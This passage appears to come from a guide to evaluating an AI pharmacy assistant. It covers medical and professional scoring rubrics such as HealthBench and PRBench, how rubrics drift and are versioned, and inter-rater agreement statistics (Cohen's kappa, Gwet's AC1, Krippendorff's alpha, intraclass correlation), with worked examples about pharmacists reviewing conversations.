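A minimum score doesn't replace a veto either. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that averages reward scattered correct points in an answer that omits key safety checks. They give each medical case 30 pass/fail criteria and no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10, which is about the number that physicians' answers met. Above that level, credit rises with every criterion met, so an answer that missed only the instruction to call an ambulance would get 95% of full credit.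 Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't capture how severe an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

With a veto, a single mistaken score can fail a good conversation. If pharmacists wrongly scored 1% of good conversations as 0 on each of the four veto dimensions, and these mistakes were independent, 3.9% of good conversations would fail, nearly four times the true failure rate. The chain should therefore have a second pharmacist check every veto, and should avoid adding vetoes for minor faults.

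### HealthBench

The best-known rubric for health advice is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who practice in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria, or nearly 10 per conversation.

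Physicians wrote the criteria for the particular conversation. Each criterion describes something that the next reply should or shouldn't contain and carries between −10 and +10 points, but never zero. It also belongs to one of five dimensions: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A model then grades the reply against one criterion at a time, and the score is:

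score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

A benchmark's criteria for the swollen lips might award 10 points for telling the customer to get emergency help, 5 for telling her not to take another tablet, 4 for identifying the tablets as a possible cause and 3 for a kind tone, and subtract 10 for suggesting that she can wait. The assistant's answer would score (5 + 4 + 3 − 10)/22, or 9%. Without the negative criterion, it would score 55%. Tailored criteria can therefore expose a danger clearly, but only if somebody foresaw it.

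The pharmacy can write new criteria for a few hundred test cases that it reuses, but not for 400 conversations a day, so it can keep the general rubric for live traffic. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which at least two physicians validated, resemble the general rubric because they apply across many conversations.

OpenAI used those 34 criteria to check the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on whether replies met a criterion. The grader's macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect grader, was 0.709. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a modest standard because they split on 22.5% of cases. The check also gives little evidence of how well the grader handles the tens of thousands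 of criteria written for single conversations.

Wording the criteria better would probably reduce disagreement only a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more about criteria that called for a value judgment, but the wording and length measures they tested, combined, explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

A HealthBench score also means little unless the company says which part of the benchmark it used. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2% on the full set, 46.2% on a subset of difficult conversations and 95.7% on the consensus criteria.

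Critics have found problems with both the criteria and the grading. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians weighted some criteria above others without a transparent reason. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and traced more than a third of the faults they corrected during quality control to the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. In another case, one criterion awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medicine, while another deducted 10 for the same advice.

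*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria without changing the replies. The automated judge should have changed its verdict every time, but did so in only 16.8% of cases in one test and 32.2% in another. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites. Even so, the low rates suggest that the judge was often scoring the general quality of the reply instead of applying the criterion. A company can run the same test on its own judge in an afternoon.

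HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, came out in April 2026 with 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. At least three physicians adjudicated each case over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the scoring adjusts for the length of the reply. *Position* (2026) compared the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. The audit relied mainly on an LLM and allows for an error rate of up to 3%, so some of the 28 contradictions may be mistakes in the audit.

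### Law, finance and customer support

Lawyers and financial professionals look for different things from pharmacists. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The legal rubric has separate categories for stating the law correctly, applying it to the facts and following procedure, because an answer can describe the right law and still miss a filing deadline. The financial rubric has a category for showing formulas and sources so that another professional can check the work, which a pharmacy customer rarely needs.

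Other rules from PRBench would suit any field. Each criterion covers one thing, contains all the information needed to judge it, and is objective enough for most readers to agree. The expert first picks one of six severity levels and then a number within that level. For example, "critically detrimental" allows only −10 to −8. Other experts who reviewed the criteria accepted 93.9% of them.

Customer-support rubrics depend more on a company's own procedures. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes an assistant that answers "Where is my card?" for Nubank customers. Five pass/fail checks cover card reissues, verification of what the customer entered, use of delivery data, conciseness and whether the problem was resolved. Three operations analysts labeled every example and gave written reasons, and the majority label was final.

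Software used those explanations, along with the analysts' labels, to rewrite the prompt for an automated judge. With the new prompt, the judge got 73% of the delivery-data checks right. With a short handwritten prompt, it had got 58%, barely better than the 57% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. Gupta and colleagues didn't test how much the written reasons contributed, but a label alone doesn't show which part of a procedure the assistant skipped.

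A support rubric also has to stop politeness from outweighing a breach of procedure. The judge's instructions in *GAUGE* (2026), a study of retail assistants, put policy first and professionalism last, and require a low score for "a polite agent that skipped authentication". This is close to a veto, but the judge still has to choose how low a score to give on a scale from 1 to 7.

### Reading failures before writing criteria

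Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises experts to write a strict rubric before labeling anything and to revise it wherever they disagree. Writing the rubric first is difficult because people often don't know what they object to until they see it.

Shankar and colleagues named this problem "criteria drift". Their nine participants, who all worked with LLMs professionally, graded a model's attempts to extract names from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

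Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault is clearly an improvement. Relaxing one after seeing what the model produces is harder to assess, because the reviewer may have corrected an unreasonable standard or got used to poor work. The study can't show which happened, since it had no independent standard for the right grade. It was also small, and the participants spent only about an hour on a task that wasn't their own.

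Later work suggests that practice alone doesn't fix the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) offers a way to measure how a person's ratings shift over time. Participants rated research ideas in two waves, with the same control idea in both. If someone's rating of the control rose by a point, the researchers subtracted a point from that person's second-wave ratings of the other ideas. One control idea is little evidence to base a correction on, but the pharmacy could put 20 old conversations back into the queue every few months.

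To write its first rubric, the chain could have two pharmacists read 100 failed conversations and note in plain words what went wrong in each. They would then group the notes, write a question for each group and try the questions on a new batch. The failures should come from complaints and random checks as well as the judge's flags, or the rubric will have no question for the mistakes that the judge misses. The pharmacists should also read some good answers, because a rubric drawn only from failures can leave reviewers unsure what is good enough.

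*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also argues that criteria should come from real outputs, but adds that a team needs rules for combining them into a score. Some of the pharmacy's rules, however, shouldn't depend on the outputs. If the assistant keeps answering questions about combining medicines and nobody is harmed for a month, reviewers may start to approve such answers. The chain should relax the referral rule only by an explicit decision, with a pharmacist responsible for it.

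### Keeping versions apart

When the chain adds its ruling on supplements, the number of failures will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed. Reviewers should therefore record the rubric version with every verdict. Im's two reviewers handled a revision well. Partway through, they decided that an agent that corrected its own mistake before the conversation ended had complied with the policy. They then relabeled all 120 conversations on that question and kept the original labels.

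Adapting a rubric to a country, rather than translating it directly, can change scores substantially. One of the conversations Hisada and colleagues adapted was from Brazil and concerned chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the ambulance number in Japan. Its answer scored 0.51 under a direct translation of the rubric, which required a Brazilian emergency number, and 0.84 under the Japanese version. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion for calling an ambulance, while 48 met the Japanese one.

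The average across all models and conversations rose by only 0.027 because many of the changes canceled out. A stable average is therefore poor evidence that two versions measure the same thing. Where the conversation hadn't changed, the automated grader reversed its verdict on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. It also reversed its verdict on 7.3% of the criteria that were identical in both versions, so a fair share of the reversals were probably noise.

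Rewording a criterion can change a score even if the meaning stays the same. Under the HealthBench formula, a team could give 5 points for not recommending a certain drug or take away 5 for recommending it. Suppose the only other criterion is worth 5 points, and an answer fails it but doesn't mention the drug. The answer gets 5 out of 10 under the first wording and 0 out of 5 under the second. Akyürek and colleagues avoid this by wording every criterion as the presence of something, and also offer a version of the score that adjusts for the lowest possible total.

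To compare results across two versions of the rubric, the pharmacists can score the same conversations under both. Suppose they find 42 failures in 300 randomly chosen flagged conversations under the old rubric and 51 under the new one. Next month, they find 45 in another 300 using the new rubric. The fair comparison is with 51, which suggests a slight improvement or no change, whereas comparing with 42 would make the assistant seem to have got worse. The chain shouldn't convert old figures by multiplying them by 51/42, because that ratio depends on how many customers asked about supplements.

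OpenAI similarly warns that later results may not be directly comparable with its figures for conversations about mental health as its tools evolve. It produces these figures using detailed guides to desired and undesired behavior, which it calls taxonomies.

Medical guidance changes too, so an answer that was right in May can be wrong in June. The pharmacists should judge the assistant's May answers by the rubric that applied then. But they should replace the expected answer in the test set that the chain runs before each release, because future customers need the new advice.

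## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Even with a careful rubric, two pharmacists can reach different verdicts on the same conversation. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different reviewers judge the same items. To measure it, the chain has pharmacists A and B separately give each of the same 100 traces an overall pass or fail.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
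| A passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of traces that get the same verdict from both pharmacists, here (90 + 2)/100, or 92%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from traces that both pharmacists passed. Of the six that A failed, B failed only two. A pharmacist who passed every trace without reading it would match A's verdicts 94 times, giving her a higher percent agreement with A than B has.

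### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what reviewers would reach by chance, under a stated model of chance. The best-known measure is kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*)

*Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

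In Cohen's model of chance, each reviewer keeps her own fail rate but hands out the fails at random. A and B both pass 94% of traces, so by chance they would both pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of them and both fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. Expected agreement is therefore 88.72%, and:

κ = (0.92 − 0.8872)/(1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328/0.1128 = 0.29

In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Reviewers A and B disagreed on 8% of traces, while chance alone would have produced 11.28%. Their kappa of 0.29 means they disagreed 29% less than chance predicts, which is not much of a reduction for two people with a written rubric.

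Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that this kind of correction is badly wrong when one label is very common. In his model, reviewers are certain about most items and guess on the rest. When at least one of them guesses between two labels, they agree half the time. He estimates how often guessing occurs from how evenly the labels are spread, using 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average fail rate. For A and B, this is 4 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 22.56% of traces. Half of those, 11.28%, end in a lucky agreement. His coefficient, AC1, puts that figure into the same formula:

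AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128)/(1 − 0.1128) = 0.91

The results of 0.29 and 0.91 differ only because they use different estimates of chance agreement, 88.72% for the first and 11.28% for the second. These two estimates always add up to 100% when there are two labels and both reviewers have the same fail rate. Modeling chance as a fair coin gives an expected agreement of 50% and a result of 0.84.

None of these models describes how pharmacists work. For example, no pharmacist hands out a quota of fails at random. Gwet's estimate of guessing is also odd when exactly half the verdicts are fails, because it then implies that guessing affected every trace.

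### When high agreement means little

In Gwet's example of the problem with kappa-like statistics, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both call 118 people positive, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd because he would expect such raters to be highly reliable.

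Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, defend low values of this kind. They argue that reliability requires raters to be able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, raters who label indiscriminately will also agree often. Gwet's two raters never agreed on a negative case.

For a review queue, Artstein and Poesio have the better argument. The pharmacist who passes everything gets a kappa of exactly 0 against A, but her AC1 is 0.94, higher than the 0.91 that B got by reading. A company that paid reviewers by AC1 would therefore pay her more than B, even though she did no work.

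*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used two annotators to check an AI pipeline for tracking harms. Kappa was 0.000 on some sets of items because one annotator gave every item the same label. The paper relies on high AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of strong reliability. The annotator may well have been right each time, since the pipeline's output was mostly correct. But someone who clicked "correct" without looking would have produced the same numbers, so they can't show whether the annotator checked the items.

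Calculating agreement separately for each label, as Vanbelle and colleagues recommend, is simpler and often more helpful than adding another correction for chance. For fails, this is twice the number of joint fails divided by all the fails the two reviewers gave, or 4/12 = 33%. For passes, it is 180/188 = 96%. These figures make it easy to see that A and B usually agree on passes but mostly disagree on fails. Artstein and Poesio show that when a label is rare, kappa comes close to the agreement on that label anyway.

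*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sensibly reports raw agreement alongside two chance-corrected measures, because safety labels are often lopsided. The chain should also publish the four counts in the table, which take up almost no space and let a reader calculate any of these statistics.

### Other reviewers, scales and gaps

Cohen's kappa requires the same two reviewers to label every trace, using labels that have no order. Many queues don't meet these requirements because their reviewers rotate, only one person reads some traces, and scores have several ordered levels.

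| Statistic | Reviewers | Missing ratings | Type of scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | No | Unordered labels |
| Weighted kappa | The same two throughout | No | Ordered levels |
| Fleiss' kappa | Usually three or more, with the same number per trace | No | Unordered labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Yes | Any |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | With some methods | Numbers, such as 0 to 100 |

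**Weighted kappa** counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analyzed the diagnoses that two neurologists gave 149 patients in Winnipeg, on a four-level scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same level for 43% of patients. The paper's counts give a kappa of 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. Because the choice of weights can change kappa this much, a team should make it before seeing the results and report which weights it used.

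**Fleiss' kappa** replaces percent agreement with the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If two of three pharmacists fail a trace and the third passes it, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that trace is one third. The statistic estimates chance agreement from all reviewers' pooled verdicts, so the same three people don't have to read every trace. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa.

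**Krippendorff's alpha** suits most working queues best because it tolerates gaps. Its formula uses disagreement:

α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the average disagreement between ratings of the same trace, and *Dₑ* is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, regardless of trace. Suppose three pharmacists score traces for completeness from 0 to 2 as their shifts allow.

| Trace | A | B | C |
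| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | – | – |

Trace 6 drops out because it has only one score and so no pair to compare, which leaves 11 scores. If disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, only trace 3 has any, because its two scores differ by 1. Those are 2 of the 11 scores, so *Dₒ* is (2 × 1)/11, or 0.18. The 11 scores make 55 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 72, so *Dₑ* is 72/55, or 1.31. Alpha is 1 − 0.18/1.31 = 0.86.

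If B had given trace 3 a 0 instead of a 1, alpha would fall to 0.56. Treating the scores as unordered labels gives 0.72 in both cases, because every disagreement then counts equally, whatever its size. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers and 7 of 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced quantities, so anyone reporting alpha needs to specify the type of scale.

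Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that, for two reviewers with unordered labels and no missing labels, alpha is nearly identical to Scott's pi, with a small correction for sample size. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing these statistics for evaluating language technology, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case. Alpha and kappa usually differ only slightly, but the difference grows when one reviewer fails many more traces than the other.

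**The intraclass correlation** measures the share of variation in numeric scores that comes from real differences between traces rather than from the reviewers. Suppose A scores five replies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and B gives each of them 10 points less. The consistency version is 1.00 because both put the replies in the same order with the same gaps, while the absolute agreement version is only 0.83. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend comparing the different versions, since a difference like this one shows that a reviewer is systematically harsh or lenient.

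There are also separate versions for one reviewer's score and for the average of several. The average of three pharmacists' scores is more reliable than any one pharmacist's score, so a company that normally has one person read each trace shouldn't report the figure for an average.

### How the queue itself changes kappa

Suppose two pharmacists work independently, and each catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of good conversations. In this table, their skill never changes.

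| Failures among the traces | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of one's fails that the other also fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, as in all traffic | 90% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 14%, as in the judge's flags | 87% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 59% |
| 50%, as in a balanced test set | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 76% |

In the first row, 100 out of every 10,000 random conversations are failures. Each pharmacist correctly fails 80 of those and wrongly fails 495 good conversations, for a total of 575. Both pharmacists catch 64 of the failures, and both wrongly fail about 25 of the good conversations. They therefore agree on only about 89 fails and disagree on most of the conversations that each one fails.

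For two equally skilled reviewers with independent mistakes, the general formula is:

κ = (*r* − *f*)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* is the prevalence of failures, *r* is the share of failures each reviewer catches, *f* is the share of good conversations each reviewer wrongly marks as failures, and *q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the share of all conversations each reviewer marks as failures. When failures are very rare, *p* is much smaller than *q*, and kappa is close to zero even for fairly good reviewers.

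The chain could therefore raise its kappa without training anybody, by lowering the threshold for the judge's score. At the three thresholds considered earlier, the same two pharmacists would get a kappa of 0.32 on flags below 0.7, 0.52 on flags below 0.5 and 0.60 on flags below 0.3. If the assistant improved and the share of failures among the flags fell from 14% to 7%, kappa would drop from 0.52 to 0.40, even though the pharmacists were reviewing as well as before.

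Switching to AC1 doesn't solve this, because AC1 moves in the opposite direction and is highest where failures are rarest. Percent agreement does the same. In a real queue, the good conversations that a judge flags are also probably harder to assess than ordinary ones, so the pharmacists may wrongly fail more than 5% of them.

The chain can fairly compare the kappas of two pairs of pharmacists if they judged the same traces or random halves of the same batch. It can compare this month's kappa with last month's if the rubric and the selection rule are the same and the share of fails has hardly changed. It shouldn't compare kappa on random traffic with kappa on flagged traces, or its own kappa with another company's published kappa, unless the mix of traces is similar. To track its reviewers over several years, the chain could keep a fixed set of old traces and have new reviewers judge them.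 This prevents changes in the queue from affecting the result, although reviewers who remember the traces can still affect it.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The most widely used labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch. They called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They gave no derivation for these divisions, which they described as "clearly arbitrary" and offered as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis diagnoses. Even for those diagnoses, switching from linear to quadratic weights changes the label from fair to moderate.

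The other common standard comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by human readers. Krippendorff suggested in 1980 that researchers rely on variables with an alpha above 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. According to Artstein and Poesio, an influential 1996 paper by Jean Carletta brought these figures into computational linguistics, where researchers came to treat them as targets. They add that Krippendorff's original wording about the lower figure was very cautious, and that he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

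These cut-offs are reasonable as a warning. A researcher publishing a claim based on coded texts needs to show that another team would code them in much the same way, and an alpha of 0.5 should make readers doubt that. But the cut-offs ignore prevalence, so they don't show whether reviewers are good at their job. Under Landis and Koch's labels, the same two pharmacists in the table have slight agreement on random traffic and moderate agreement on flags.

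A target of 0.80 would also require very different levels of skill in different queues. To reach 0.80 on random traffic, even two pharmacists who caught every failure could wrongly fail only about one good conversation in 400. Among the conversations the judge flagged, they could wrongly fail about one good conversation in 30.

The labels don't carry over between statistics either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's. Otherwise, the agreement between A and B would go from fair to almost perfect on the same 100 traces. James notes that researchers usually expect higher values for an intraclass correlation, often above 0.75, and cites critics who want to replace fixed thresholds with the agreement that teams achieve when they repeat a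 task.

A better standard is based on what the chain does with a verdict. A second pharmacist would confirm only 59% of fails. That may not matter much if a fail only sends a conversation to an engineer who reads it again, but it is far too low if a fail leads directly to a customer losing her account.

When verdicts are used to train a model, the pattern of disagreement can matter more than the amount. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from labels with a lot of random disagreement, but badly from more consistent labels whose disagreements followed a pattern. A single reviewer who fails every informal reply could damage a training set more than several careless reviewers, even if kappa is higher.

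### How many traces to review twice

A kappa from 100 traces is very uncertain. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* uses a common approximation for the 95% confidence interval with *n* items:

half-width ≈ 1.96 × √(*Pₒ*(1 − *Pₒ*)/*n*)/(1 − *Pₑ*)

For A and B, this gives 0.29 plus or minus 0.47. The approximation is crude when one label is rare, and a fuller formula gives an interval from about −0.07 to 0.65. Both intervals include zero, which means no agreement beyond chance, and values that most people would call good agreement. Only 10 of the 100 traces got a fail from any reviewer, and those 10 largely determine the result.

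For flagged conversations with a 14% failure rate and the two pharmacists in the earlier table, the fuller formula gives about 135 double reviews for an interval of plus or minus 0.2, and 540 for plus or minus 0.1. If the chain uses 40 of its 400 daily reviews for second readings, it can collect 540 in two weeks. That seems worth doing once or twice a year, or after a major change to the rubric.

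Medical studies often accept less precision. *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score*, a study of wound infections after cesarean sections, planned for 102 patients and three raters to estimate a kappa of 0.5 to within 0.2. It expected deep infections in 1% of patients, or about one of the 102, so the result could show almost nothing about whether the raters recognize such infections.

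A rule from Krippendorff, which Artstein and Poesio summarize, guards against this by requiring each label to be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. If each reviewer fails a share *q* of traces, the sample needs at least 5/*q*² traces. That is about 1,400 for A and B, who each failed 6%, and about 210 for flagged conversations, where each pharmacist fails 15.5%.

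Teams usually calculate the confidence interval for alpha by bootstrapping. They randomly resample the traces with replacement thousands of times, recalculate alpha each time and take the middle 95% of the results. Testing only whether kappa is above zero isn't much use, because reviewers who have read the rubric should agree more often than they would by chance.

The numbers also mean little unless the two reviewers work separately. Artstein and Poesio point out that if coders discuss their judgments or settle them by majority vote, their agreement is no longer evidence that the written instructions work. Long-standing colleagues can agree because of shared habits that aren't in the rubric, so the chain should include a newer pharmacist. The second reviewer shouldn't see the earlier verdict, and the team should calculate agreement before it resolves differences, as *Move Fast and Mend Things*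 did.

The traces for double review should be a random sample of the queue. The chain already has a second pharmacist check every veto, but those checks can't be used to calculate kappa because they leave out every conversation the first pharmacist passed. They show only how many vetoes the second pharmacist confirms.

### A separate figure for each dimension

Pooling the scores from all five dimensions of the pharmacy's rubric into one kappa can produce a fairly high value even if the reviewers agree no better than chance on any single dimension.

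Suppose two pharmacists each mark 90% of replies as stiff and 10% as missing a referral, but choose the replies at random. They agree 82% of the time on each dimension, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0 on each. If an analyst pools the verdicts from both dimensions, each pharmacist has marked half of all items as faulty. Expected agreement falls to 50% while observed agreement stays at 82%, so kappa rises to 0.64. This increase reflects only the pharmacists' shared knowledge that stiff replies are common and missed referrals are rare.

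The overall verdict also needs its own agreement figure. Reviewer A might fail the ibuprofen conversation for safety and Reviewer B for referral, so they agree on the verdict but disagree on both criteria. Those disagreements matter to an engineer who has to fix the assistant.

Some dimensions will never have enough data for a useful kappa. If each pharmacist gives a 0 for safety to 3% of flagged conversations, Krippendorff's rule requires about 5,600 double reviews, or 140 days at 40 a day. The chain would do better to report the raw counts for safety and have a senior pharmacist read every disagreement.

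### Agreement without accuracy

Verdicts are reliable when reviewers agree on them, and valid when they measure what they are supposed to measure. A rubric that failed every reply longer than 200 words would produce near-perfect agreement without measuring safety. Two pharmacists who had learned the same outdated rule about ibuprofen would agree on every conversation that mentioned the drug and be wrong each time.

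Shared mistakes raise kappa. The two pharmacists each catch 80% of failures among the judge's flags. If their misses are independent, kappa is 0.52, and only 4% of failures get past both of them. If they had the same training and miss exactly the same failures, kappa rises to 0.69 and 20% of failures get past both, although each pharmacist is as accurate as before.

Time pressure can have a similar effect. James cites research suggesting that tight deadlines push annotators toward superficial judgments, which may inflate agreement. For example, pharmacists who are behind on their reviews may all start to pass any reply that sounds confident and mentions a leaflet.

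Low agreement limits how much the chain can trust any one verdict, but it doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because competent pharmacists can disagree about a hard case. To check whether verdicts are correct, the chain needs evidence beyond the two pharmacists' verdicts, such as a specialist's judgment of a sample that includes traces both pharmacists passed, or a record of which customers later came to harm.

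## Telling reviewer error from real disagreement

Two pharmacists may keep disagreeing even if neither needs retraining. A conversation may have no single right verdict, the rubric may not make the right verdict clear, or the pharmacists may have seen different evidence.

A customer on antibiotics asks whether she can have a glass of wine, and the assistant correctly says that she can with this particular drug. One pharmacist passes the answer. Another gives it 0 for referral because she thinks the rule on combining medicines covers alcohol. The rubric has a ruling on supplements but none on alcohol, so the pharmacy chain needs to add one. More training on the existing text would not settle whether the rule covers alcohol.

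Another customer asks "Can I take two?" and the assistant says yes. One pharmacist opens the whole conversation, sees that the customer had named an ordinary painkiller earlier, and passes the answer. Her colleague's screen shows only the last exchange, so he fails the answer as reckless. They would probably agree if they saw the same text, and an engineer can change the display so that they do.

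A third customer has felt low since she started a new contraceptive pill. The assistant books a call with a pharmacist for that afternoon and asks whether she has had thoughts of harming herself. One pharmacist reviewing the conversation thinks the question is good practice, and another thinks it is frightening to read on a shop's website. Both have read everything and understand the rubric, but they disagree about how a pharmacy's chatbot should treat a customer who feels low. Somebody at the chain has to choose a policy.

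A pharmacist needs retraining when she misapplies a rule that clearly covers the conversation. To look for such errors, the chain can have each pharmacist review some of the disputed conversations again a few weeks later. If she reverses half of her verdicts, she was probably guessing or not paying attention. If she repeats them, someone should read her reasons, because she may have learned a rule wrongly and applied it consistently.

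Retraining the harshest and most lenient physicians who graded replies for HealthBench would have done almost nothing to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences between physicians, such as general harshness, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Leaving out the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Carelessness may still have played a part, because about 82% of the variation came from neither the physician nor the criterion, and that remainder includes lapses of attention.

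Missing information mattered more, with the odds of disagreement about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree on how to handle an open question but make different assumptions about missing details. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

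### Clinicians rating ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 model responses involving serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair inter-rater reliability". How good that agreement is depends on how the verdicts split between desirable and undesirable. This table uses 74% agreement and assumes both clinicians in a pair judge the same share of responses desirable.

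| Split between the two verdicts | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 70/30 | 58% | 0.38 |
| 80/20 | 68% | 0.19 |

OpenAI doesn't publish a kappa or how often the clinicians gave each verdict. If it used "fair" as Landis and Koch do, for a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40, the less common verdict made up roughly 21% to 32% of the total, but OpenAI may have meant the word loosely. It doesn't say how many clinicians rated each response, whether they worked separately, whether they knew which model had written it, or what happened when they disagreed.

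The 74% agreement rate can't show whether the clinicians made mistakes. If every response had one right verdict and their mistakes were independent, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician was right about 85% of the time. But if the two clinicians in each pair came from schools of thought that disagree on 26% of responses, agreement would also be 74% even if nobody made a mistake.

The disagreement only slightly weakens OpenAI's main finding that clinicians saw 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Random rating mistakes usually make two models look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created a gap that large. But a shared preference among raters could have widened it. Clinicians in the same network also wrote ideal responses for OpenAI, so some raters may have rewarded a style they had helped to set.

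In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined why such experts disagree. Three psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to rate 360 answers to invented mental health messages. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which suggests consistently opposed views more than carelessness. In interviews, they described approaches that variously emphasized immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture.

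Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve this kind of disagreement, but they base that strong claim on only three people. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that calibrated clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 when they rated the safety of simulated conversations. Its rubric asks a narrower set of questions in a structured flow, which may have removed confusion or left out the questions on which clinicians differ. Agreement also depends on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), the same two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on whether replies were soothing but only 0.40 on "Endorse", although with 60 replies the second figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

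### Qualification and known-answer items

Testing reviewers before they start is usually cheaper than throwing away their work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students would have cost less, at $68.75 per 100. Pharmacists are less likely to click at random, but a good pharmacist may still not know the chain's rubric. New reviewers could judge 30 old conversations alone and then discuss their answers with an experienced colleague.

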